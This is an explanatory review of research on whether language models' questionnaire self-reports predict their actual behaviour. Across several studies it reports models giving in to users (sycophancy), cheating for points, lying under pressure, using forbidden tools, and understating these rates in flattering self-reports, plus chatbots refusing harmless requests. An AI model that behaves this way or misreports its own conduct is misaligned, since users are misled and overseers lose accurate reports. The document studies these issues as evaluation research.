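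The chatbots' scores on three inventories correlated with each other at .85 on average. The scores correlated with users' ratings of the chatbots at about .58 for agreeableness and below .50 for the other four traits. Noise in the ratings may explain part of this gap, because each chatbot had only one user, who rated each trait with three items. If such ratings had a reliability of .50, correcting for it would raise the agreeableness correlation to .82.

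The users' ratings also depended on the task. In all five tasks, chatbots told to be agreeable scored 1.8 to 2.7 points higher on agreeableness than those told to be disagreeable. For conscientiousness, the difference was 1.4 points in travel planning but close to zero in guided learning and social support. Each of these averages comes from only ten users, so small differences are unreliable, but a social support chat may also offer few chances to be organised or careless. An evaluator who tests a trait in only one task could therefore miss a difference that is obvious in another.

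All these models are now old, and the chatbots in the third study had assigned characters, so the results are weak evidence of how well a default model describes itself.

### *The Personality Illusion*: how training changes the answers

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, based mainly at Caltech, ran a broader test in *The Personality Illusion* (2025). They studied how training changes models' self-descriptions, whether those descriptions predict behaviour, and whether persona prompts change both.

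For the first part, they gave six base models and their instruction-tuned versions the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. With the other traits held constant, each one-standard-deviation increase in openness multiplied the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. The tuned models' answers varied less on every trait except agreeableness.

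In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were clearly linked to it. Han and colleagues interpret the tuned models' pattern as a more coherent, human-like profile, but a tendency to give flattering answers would produce the same pattern. Most of the Big Five also merged into one trait in the later study of 244 default models.

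### Card games, stereotypes and changing one's mind

In the second part, 12 instruction-tuned models did tasks adapted from psychology. They were the six small models and six larger ones, including Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Honesty had two measures, so there were five scores:

| Behaviour | What the model did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones | Willingness to take risks |
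| Social bias | Matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of the preference for one group |
| Honesty about knowledge | Answered factual questions, half of them with invented names or things added, and stated its confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Honesty on reflection | Reviewed its answer and stated its confidence again | Gap between the two statements of confidence |
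| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's opinion |

The researchers used studies of people to predict whether a trait would go with more or less of a behaviour. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with strong self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should make only about 5 per cent significant, so the scores may have had some relation to behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant links went in the direction expected from the human findings, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

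Han and colleagues also calculated how often the links went in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. The share ranged from 45 per cent for neuroticism to 62 per cent for agreeableness, and from 45 to 57 per cent across the tasks. It was 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's result was significantly better than chance. If the true share were 50 per cent for all 12 models and their results were independent, there would be a 46 per cent probability of at least one significant result. The higher shares for several large models therefore don't establish that self-knowledge improves with size.

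The figures for individual models come from a weak test. Because the researchers analysed each model separately, its scores could vary only with the system prompt, the temperature and the run. Their statistical analysis also accounted for differences between prompts and between temperatures, so it mainly compared runs. If a model described itself as cautious and consistently turned over few cards, this analysis could easily miss the agreement. There is no reason to expect the model to take slightly fewer cards in the runs where its ratings are slightly more cautious. A result near 50 per cent is therefore likely even if the model's average self-description is accurate.

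Han and colleagues also analysed the models together, taking in the differences between them, and again found few consistent links between self-reports and behaviour. This is better evidence for a gap between the two, though the study covered only 12 models, several from the same families. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, later argued that studies like this one used traits too broad to predict specific behaviours well, even in people.

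### Persona prompts that change the answers more than the conduct

In the third part, the researchers deliberately changed the models' character, which avoids the problem of small differences between runs. Using three styles of persona prompt, they told the 12 models to be agreeable and measured agreeableness and sycophancy, then told them to be self-regulated and measured self-regulation and risk-taking.

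To compare the effects, they tested how well each measure revealed whether a model had received the persona prompt. The coefficients are changes in log-odds for each standard deviation of the measure:

| Persona | Coefficient for the self-reported trait | Coefficient for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

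With one prompt style, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03). Sycophancy predicted the persona significantly with at least one style, but only weakly, and risk-taking did not predict it significantly with any style. The persona prompts evidently changed the models' self-ratings far more than they changed these two behaviours.

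Two tasks can't show that persona prompts have no effect on behaviour in general. A person can be warm and considerate without changing their mind about a moral dilemma, so the sycophancy task may be a poor test of agreeableness. Users in the study by Zou and colleagues easily noticed when a chatbot was meant to be agreeable, and assigned traits also affected the status updates that Serapio-García and colleagues collected. Persona prompts seem to change a model's tone more readily than its decisions in tasks that leave little room for tone. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2026, is suitably careful in describing the effect on behaviour as "much weaker".

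The researchers tested only models that don't reason before answering, and even the strongest of them are now well behind current models. They suggest studying reasoning models in future work.

### Answers to everyday questions

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University compared models' questionnaire scores with their tendencies in ordinary conversation. They used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five ready-made answers. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar the answers were to their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires. An answer counts as expressing a trait if its ratings correlated at .30 or more with the raters' scores on that trait.

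The researchers calculated the probability that each of eight open models would produce each answer. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families and had 4 to 235 billion parameters. A model's score *T* for a trait was

$$T = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{a=1}^{n_q}\ln p_{qa}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the number of questions with at least one answer expressing the trait, *n*_q is the number of such answers to question *q*, and *p*_qa is the probability of answer *a* to that question. The formula averages the log-probabilities within each question, then across questions.

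This gave each model two rankings of the Big Five, one from the probabilities and one from the BFI. The rank correlation between them averaged .26, significantly lower than the .77 between rankings from the BFI and a ten-item version of it. For ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, the questionnaires also agreed much better with each other (.74) than with the probabilities (.31 and .28).

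The correlations for single models ranged from −.50 to .90, but each compares rankings of only five traits. Two random rankings of five things have a correlation of at least .50, positive or negative, 45 per cent of the time. If the eight models were independent, the standard error of their average would be about .18, so the true average could plausibly be zero or above .50.

The scoring method is also a problem because it compares the probabilities of different texts. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, because every extra token lowers it. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average probability per token, and the gap remained. But style could still affect the scores. A conscientious answer could be more probable than a neurotic one because it is closer to a chatbot's usual style, whatever the model's tendencies. Ranking the models on one trait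 at a time would avoid this, but eight models are too few to rank reliably.

A low correlation would also be unsurprising if the questionnaires and the ready-made answers measured unrelated things. Song and colleagues checked this with the human data. They used four-fifths of the participants to find out which traits each answer expressed. Among the remaining participants, questionnaire scores predicted which answers people found similar to their own thinking, so the two methods measure related things in people.

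The researchers then gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as an older person or someone with right-wing views. They compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite, the changes averaged .60 on the longer values questionnaire and .47 on the shorter one. For the answer probabilities, the average was −.03. The personas changed these probabilities, but not in ways that resembled the real group differences. This agrees with the persona experiment by Han and colleagues, which used a different method and mostly different models.

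Because the answers are ready-made, the study doesn't show what the models would write themselves. The answers were at least plausible. When Song and colleagues ranked the five answers to a question together with ten that the model had generated, the best of the five typically came fourth out of 15. The method also needs access to token probabilities, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

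### From questionnaire statements to advice

A low correlation between self-reports and behavior may only mean that the task has little to do with the questionnaire items. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by writing the tasks from the items. Lee and colleagues had also used scenarios in their TRAIT test because self-ratings might not carry over to real situations.

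Taubenfeld and colleagues began with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that couldn't be reworded as general advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and reworded the other 155. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. A language model then generated 16 situational judgement tests from each statement. Each test describes a realistic dilemma and two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. Three people checked every test, and 2,262 passed. Ten people then chose the better action in each.

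The researchers gave the dilemmas to 25 models, which answered in their own words 20 times each. They told the models to recommend a single course of action, so the results describe what models advise when a user insists on a clear answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each answer by which of the two actions it recommended. Its classifications matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked, which suggests an error rate below about 3 per cent.

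The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. Many models described themselves as low in impulsiveness, for example by agreeing that people should think before acting, but often recommended the impulsive action.

Random variation in the advice is unlikely to explain why the models didn't follow the principle they had endorsed. Even in dilemmas that split the ten people evenly, repeated answers from the same model recommended the same action more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

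This gap doesn't necessarily make the self-reports wrong. "Think before acting" can be good general advice even if a particular situation calls for a quick decision, and the tests were meant to pose real dilemmas. People who endorse the same principle would also make exceptions. To find out whether the gap is larger in models, researchers would have to compare people's own ratings of the statements with their choices in the same dilemmas. Recommending an impulsive action also differs from acting impulsively, so the result applies to chatbots as advisers and may not extend to software agents that carry out tasks themselves.

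### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

The studies described so far used questionnaires written for people. If the scores don't predict behaviour, either the models' self-descriptions are uninformative or human traits are the wrong things to ask about. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tried to distinguish these explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

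He wrote 300 items about behaviors that differ between chatbots, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 are multiple-choice scenarios. The statements describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations.

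Contreras then used factor analysis to find which statements went together. He kept 100 statements that formed five factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. The factors were nearly the same in both halves of the runs and when he left out one developer at a time, except that the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's models. None of the factors correlated significantly with BFI scores after he corrected for the number of tests, so they are not the Big Five under new names.

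To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. Every model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of a sample of 300 answers, or about 37 ratings per model. Three models also served as judges and rated all 2,500 answers, but none rated models from its own developer.

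The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The corrected column allows for unreliability in both the questionnaire and the people's ratings.

| Factor | Typical of a high score | Self-report and people | Reliability of people's ratings | Corrected | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | .18 | .47 | .26 | .53 | .59 |
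| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .31 | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .62 | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | .50 | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .31 | .71 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | | | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. People and model judges agreed much better, at .51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

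The result for guardedness is the most convincing. People's ratings were most reliable for this trait, and the confidence interval for their correlation with self-reports has an upper limit of .16. Dividing it by √.62 to allow for noise raises it only to .20. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the other models, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

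The evidence on responsiveness and boldness is weaker, because 25 models are too few to exclude a substantial link. Their intervals reach .46 and .47, which would be about .67 after correction. The average over all five factors is more precise. Its upper limit of .18 becomes roughly .27 with the same kind of correction, still well below the correlations of .42 to .56 between people's trait scores and their average self-reported behaviour.

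### Verbosity, the partial exception

Self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with people's ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect questionnaire could hardly have correlated with them above .56. Dividing .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of about .71, but this is little more than a guess because the confidence interval around .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Correcting both ends in the same way gives a range from about −.3 to above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

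He found some support when he analysed the 20 requests separately. The correlation was positive for 13 of them and averaged .22, which was significant. Verbosity was the only factor with a reliably positive result in this analysis.

The models' verbosity scores didn't predict how much they wrote. The correlation with words per answer was only .12, but it was .26 with the number of disclaimers and .35 with unprompted offers of further help. The scores may reflect whether readers feel an answer contains things they didn't ask for, which is closer than length to what the test items describe.

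Counting words and phrases can provide a check that doesn't depend on raters, but the counts need checking too. Contreras also counted typical refusal phrases, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded (a correlation of −.42), so he didn't use the count as evidence. The count also correlated at .39 with self-reported guardedness. Without the comparison to human ratings, a researcher might have concluded that self-reported guardedness predicts refusals.

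### When the judge is also a language model

The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings from model judges but only .18 with ratings from people. Researchers using only model judges, as many do to save time and money, would have concluded that the questionnaire measured responsiveness fairly well.

Some of the difference comes from noise, since the model judges rated every answer and people rated only a sample. But correcting for the unreliability of people's ratings raises .18 only to .26. Contreras also tested whether one shared quality could explain all the ratings. If self-report, people's ratings and judges' ratings reflect a single quality with strengths *a*, *c* and *b*, all between 0 and 1, then

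$$r_{\text{self, people}} = ac \;\geq\; (ab)(bc) = r_{\text{self, judges}}\times r_{\text{people, judges}}$$

because *b*² is at most 1. The product on the right is about .32 in this study, and the observed correlation on the left is .18. That suggests the self-reports and the model judges share something that people's ratings lack. With 25 models, however, the shortfall could be chance.

Comparing .53 with .18 directly gave a p-value of .042, but Contreras did not correct for multiple tests. Testing all five factors would require a threshold of about .01, so the finding needs replication. The correlation between self-reports and the judges' ratings was .67 after he controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these obvious features of the text don't seem to explain the finding.

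The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The judges apparently treated length as verbosity, while people also considered other things.

Model judges can share the same bias, so agreement among several of them doesn't rule it out. A better safeguard is to have people rate a sample of the answers and to compare their ratings with the judges' separately for each trait. This matters most for broad qualities such as responsiveness. There is less room for bias when a judge decides which of two opposite actions an answer recommends, as in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

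### Explanations that the study rules out

Contreras's results rule out the use of unsuitable human traits as the main explanation for the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. The items described chatbot behaviour and the factors came from the models' own answers, yet the scores barely predicted how people rated the models. Inconsistent answers can't explain the gap either, because each model gave nearly the same average scores in different runs. Noisy ratings are also unlikely to explain the gap for guardedness.

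How the models were tested may still matter. Only 20 requests represented all of their behaviour, and some may have given the models too little opportunity to differ. The 25 models are not independent, since several come from the same developers. Models' answers to a formal questionnaire might also have little to do with how they behave in ordinary chat. Results from the 60 scenario items support this possibility, because the models ranked quite differently on them than on statements about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −.07.

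A correlation across models also can't show whether a self-description they all share is accurate. If all 25 models say they are polite and all of them are, politeness scores won't correlate with anything, although every self-description is true. The study by Contreras is therefore strong evidence against using self-reports to decide which model is more cautious, but much weaker evidence that a model's description of itself is false.

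## Why general statements fail to predict behaviour in particular situations

If a model agrees with the statement "I am careful" and then acts carelessly, the statement may have been too general to apply to the task. The task may also have come in a new conversation that did not include the model's earlier answer, or the answer may have described AI assistants in general rather than that model. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, as well as the possibility that numerical ratings are a poor way to measure a model's state.

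### Broad traits and specific intentions

Psychologists who want to predict one behaviour usually ask about that behaviour. According to Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on whether people think the action is good (attitude), whether they feel others expect it (subjective norm) and whether they think they can do it (perceived control). Questionnaire items based on the theory name the action and the context.

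Kocielnik and colleagues compared task-specific items with the BFI in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They used the same kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*: the card game, moral dilemmas, factual questions and word associations. For each task, they wrote items about two policies. In the card game, these were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and one item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

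A model rated the items for one policy and then did the task in the same conversation. The researchers didn't tell it to act on its answers. They scored how closely its behaviour matched the policy in the questionnaire. Each model did this for both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave 54 pairs of scores to correlate.

The table shows the average correlations within models. The specific items measure attitude in the honesty task and intention in the other tasks. A negative value means the result was opposite to the expected direction.

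| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | .22 | .06 | .12 |
| Giving in to a user (sycophancy) | .47 | .06 | −.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .07 | .53 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.03 | −.66 |

Across the first three tasks, the specific items had a combined correlation of .40 with behaviour in the same conversation. The researchers call this human-level, because intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47 in people. Only three of the 88 correlations for Big Five traits were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant correlations.

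The correlations for people and models are only loosely comparable. The human figure measures whether people with stronger intentions are more likely to act. The figure for models is based on correlations calculated separately for each model, from its answers about two policies. In every task except the card game, the results form two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mainly reflects whether the model behaved more in line with the policy it endorsed more strongly. Two clusters can easily produce an extreme value. On honesty, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of .97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of −.73. An average of such values is a weak basis for predicting what another model would do.

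Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether a larger difference between a model's two sets of answers went with a larger difference in its behaviour. The correlation was .46 in the card game but close to zero (−.02) for sycophancy. The check doesn't suit the honesty task because its two policies are not opposites.

The Big Five scores also had little chance of predicting behaviour, because a model's runs differed only in technical settings, as in *The Personality Illusion*. When the researchers repeated a setting in another session, the two sets of trait scores correlated at only .01 to .10, so the differences in scores between runs were almost entirely noise.

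A second version of the experiment used personas, which gave trait scores a better chance of predicting behaviour. Openness scores now correlated at .61 between sessions, but the best trait for each task still correlated with behaviour at only −.08 to .21 in the same conversation and −.07 to .07 in separate ones. This is better evidence that Big Five items are too broad for these tasks. The comparison is still uneven because the specific items name the behaviour and the BFI doesn't, but the researchers intended this to test the effect of being specific.

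The breadth of the statements can't be the whole explanation. Contreras wrote items about what chatbots do, and Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas directly from the questionnaire statements, yet both found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. In both studies, the models answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations.

### When the answers are no longer in the context

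Kocielnik and colleagues tested the effect of context by running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings (last column of the table). For sycophancy, the relationship disappeared. For honesty, most of it remained, but this was because of three models with correlations of .86 to .97. Seven of the others had correlations of .15 or less. In the card game, the relationship was weak whether or not the conversations were separate.

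Pooled across the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, at about .65 each. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from .72 in a single conversation to −.14, so the single-conversation test alone would have made its self-knowledge look unusually accurate.

The models' answers didn't change much when the task moved to another conversation. Self-reports about sycophancy correlated at .59 between the two arrangements, but the sycophantic behaviour itself correlated at −.02. Filling in the questionnaire had changed what the models did next, as their average behaviour shows:

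| What came before the task | Cards turned over, out of 32 | Dilemmas in which the model gave in |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| BFI | 13.2 | 17% |
| Items about avoiding losses, or about judging independently | 8.1 | 0% |
| Items about seeking gains, or about deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |

Rating statements about independent judgement stopped the models from giving in at all. Even the BFI, which mentions neither cards nor disagreements, made them take more risks and give in less often. A safety tester who gives a personality test and then checks for sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore badly underestimate how often the model gives in to ordinary users. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend running the two tests in separate sessions for this reason.

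Implicit bias is the exception, with a strongly negative correlation in both arrangements. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. A simpler reading is that the models endorsed sorting words without bias but produced stereotyped pairings whatever they had endorsed. Their behaviour on this task was nearly identical in the two arrangements (a correlation of .98). That would be enough to produce the negative correlation, even if stronger intentions don't make the bias worse. When the researchers compared differences between the two policies, the correlation was slightly positive, at .16.

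The researchers tested whether a model without a character lacks a stable identity to carry from one conversation to the next. They assigned 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a TV set designer. Self-reports became more consistent between sessions, and the correlation for intentions rose from .53 to .67. But none of the nine models that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour regained it. On honesty, the correlation in separate sessions fell from .53 to .38.

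This agrees with the persona experiment in *The Personality Illusion*, but it is a weak test of personas in general. Knowing that someone used to throw the discus doesn't help predict whether they defer to others in a moral dilemma. Personas that specify the relevant behaviour might do better.

### Describing AI assistants in general

A model could answer a questionnaire sensibly and consistently without describing itself. Its training data includes a great deal of text about AI assistants, which it could draw on to answer questions about what "you" would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking the same questions about the model itself and about "capable AI agents in general".

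The researchers use nine behavioural tests, including tests of discrimination, sycophancy, cheating for points, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each test has many conditions, which in the sycophancy test are academic subjects such as law or physics. The model answers multiple-choice questions, a user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. They then ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations, and correlate its predictions with the measured rates across subjects.

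The study covered nine models: six small or mid-sized ones and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of which the researchers tested with and without reasoning. These are the average correlations over models and tests:

| Information in the prompt | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 |
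| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 | .35 |

Models' answers predicted behaviour better when the models could see the test questions, but asking models about themselves did not improve prediction. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar compared the predictions each model made after seeing the test questions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The fit was .27 for its own behaviour and .25 for the other models' behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better than any of these answers, at .53.

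The .04 correlation for direct self-report should be read with care because models often gave the same answer for every condition, usually 0 per cent, and the researchers counted this as a correlation of zero. The correlation was higher, at .22, when the researchers asked models which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour. This format doesn't require a model to report a rate of bad behaviour. The results don't include answers to the same question about AI agents in general, so we can't tell whether the .22 reflects self-knowledge or general knowledge about AI assistants.

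On some tests, almost nothing about a model's behaviour was specific to that model, which could explain its poor predictions about itself. For example, the models found the same academic subjects difficult, so only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in their accuracy was specific to a model. But the share was about 97 per cent in a test of whether an airline service agent breaks company policy under pressure from a customer, and the models' predictions about themselves were poor there too. In that test, however, even the exact-questions version showed them only the start of a long interaction.

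No people took part, so the study doesn't show that models know themselves less well than people do. Few people could say whether they give in more often about law or about physics. The models may have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated at .12 with the model's own behaviour. The researchers point out that this could also come from reading the questions well.

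The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Direct self-reports averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. In a test of whether models use a forbidden tool under pressure, they were 42 points too low, because every model answered zero in every situation. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave figures 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the accuracy test, they gave higher figures for themselves, so they weren't just choosing low numbers.

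The models understated their cheating more when the questions were more explicit. One small Gemini model predicted that 75 per cent of the time it would choose a wrong answer that earned more points. When the prompt explained what the test counted as cheating, its prediction fell to zero. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that the models would understate their behaviour, but they added the comparison between levels of explicitness after seeing the final results, so that comparison is exploratory.

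The researchers registered 13 predictions before scoring the final data. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. One of the failed predictions concerned model size. The larger models' self-reports were only .02 better than those of the smaller ones, but the confidence interval runs from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement with size remains possible.

A shared picture of AI assistants would explain why models give similar, desirable answers to personality inventories. But the models in the study by Contreras also described themselves in reliably different ways, so if they were all drawing on general knowledge, they must have drawn on somewhat different versions of it.

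### When the question changes the state

Answers to inventories are numbers, and asking for a number might itself disturb what the tester wants to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined this in *Don't Ask* by comparing models' ratings with their internal computations. They studied four states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

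For each state, the researchers built a probe, which measures the state from the model's internal values. For happiness, they had the model answer neutral questions while acting happy and again while acting sad. The difference between the average internal values in the two cases gives a direction, and the probe score shows how far along it the model's values lie at any moment. The researchers checked the probes by pushing the models' internal values along each direction and having another model judge pairs of responses. The judge picked the response meant to sound happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive in 63 to 97 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

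Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, states such as how happy it was "right now", and removed the question before continuing the conversation. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

Ratings were only weakly related to the probe score for the response before the question. A difference of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. The relationship was stronger just before the model answered the question, at 0.09 to 0.33. By then, the question had moved the probe score about 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply.

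The ratings also were not specific to the state in the question. A rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A model's ratings of its own state correlated with its ratings of the user's state nearly as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant". Among models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, larger ones were no better at reporting their state before the question.

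However, when Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model along the direction for a state, its rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The information along that direction evidently influences the rating, as do many other factors.

The shift of 3.1 standard deviations may have little to do with emotion. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the scores just as much, so the cause could be the request for a single digit. The stronger relationship measured after the question is also partly suspect, because the researchers took that reading at the step that produces the rating, and the probe may have picked up the number the model was about to give. The weak relationship measured before the question doesn't have this problem.

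These results show that a rating can depend on something inside a model and still fail to measure the thing named in the question. They don't show that a rating for "Is talkative" is wrong, because they concern passing states rather than the lasting tendencies that personality items are meant to measure, and because they come from fairly small models that gave ratings without reasoning first.

### Behaviour that training has put there

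The best evidence that models can describe themselves comes from models that researchers trained to behave in a particular way. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a single tendency, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles or writing code with security flaws. The examples showed the behaviour but never described it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as more inclined to take risks, and those trained on flawed code reported that their code was insecure.

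In *The Personality Illusion*, persona prompts changed models' self-descriptions much more than their behaviour. Here, training changed the models' behaviour, and their self-descriptions changed accordingly. Self-reports can therefore contain information about behaviour, at least when two versions of the same model differ in one strong tendency. Finished chatbots from different companies differ in many smaller ways at once, which may be much harder to detect with a questionnaire.

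Training a model on risky gambles might make it more like a risk-taking character in general, which would affect both its choices and its answers about itself. The two could then match without the model observing its own behaviour. This hardly matters to a tester, since a shared cause is enough to make a self-report useful. But testers have to show the connection for each behaviour, because training can also change a model's answers without changing its choices, or the reverse.

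Blandfort and Pawar tried to train self-knowledge directly by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests, or from predicting a single response to predicting a general tendency.

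### Single acts and averages over many situations

Defenders of personality tests have another reply, the aggregation argument, which comes from the long dispute that Mischel began in 1968. A trait may barely predict what someone does on one occasion because one occasion is a poor sample of their behaviour. An extraverted person can be quiet at a funeral or when they have a headache. Averaging over many occasions cancels out these influences, and the trait becomes visible.

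Suppose that a trait score correlates at *r* with behaviour in any one situation, and that behaviour in any two situations correlates at *c* across respondents. The correlation between the trait and the average behaviour in *n* situations is then

$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

If *r* is .20 and *c* is .10, the correlation with average behaviour is .20 for one situation, .35 for four, .53 for twenty and .61 for a hundred. These illustrative values show how a weak predictor of single acts can predict averages well, as trait scores do in the studies where people reported their behaviour several times a day. Averaging doesn't help if *r* is zero.

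The argument is a fair objection to any study that compares a broad trait with behaviour in one card game. Repeating the same task many times isn't enough to answer the objection, because averaging twenty runs of one dilemma reduces the randomness in the model's answers but leaves the peculiarities of the dilemma.

In a small test, Kocielnik and colleagues treated each model as a respondent and compared its average trait scores with its average behaviour. Some of the relationships were much larger than those within models, as the argument predicts. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, with a standardised coefficient of .63. But only four of the eight coefficients had the expected sign, and the largest of all was not among them. Models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias (−.96). Eleven models and one task for each behaviour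 provide too little evidence for the paper's suggestion that self-reports are useful for choosing between models.

The study by Contreras tests the argument more directly, because it had more models and averaged people's ratings over several requests. The average correlation with self-reports had an upper limit of about .27 after correction for noise, which is below the .35 that four situations would give in the illustration above. But four requests per factor is still a small sample of what a chatbot does, and the questionnaire measured tendencies specific to chatbots, so the result doesn't settle whether the argument holds for the Big Five. The Seoul National University study covered far more situations, but it compared traits within each model rather than comparing models.

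Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour as rates over many samples and left out cases where the rates were too noisy to predict, so the unreliability of single acts can't explain their weak correlations. However, they tested whether a model knows in which situations it misbehaves, while the aggregation argument is about how often it behaves a certain way overall. Their tool-misuse test offers some indirect evidence on overall rates. Every model claimed a rate of zero, so no amount of averaging could have made those self-reports distinguish one model from another.

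A study that fully answered the argument would need many models and dozens of varied situations for each trait. Even then, averaging across situations might hide important patterns. In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable ways of reacting to particular kinds of situation. One person may be reliably quiet with strangers and talkative with friends, while another is the reverse, and both could have the same average. Likewise, a model might always be cautious about medicine and bold about investments, and an average would hide this difference from someone who wants to use it for either.

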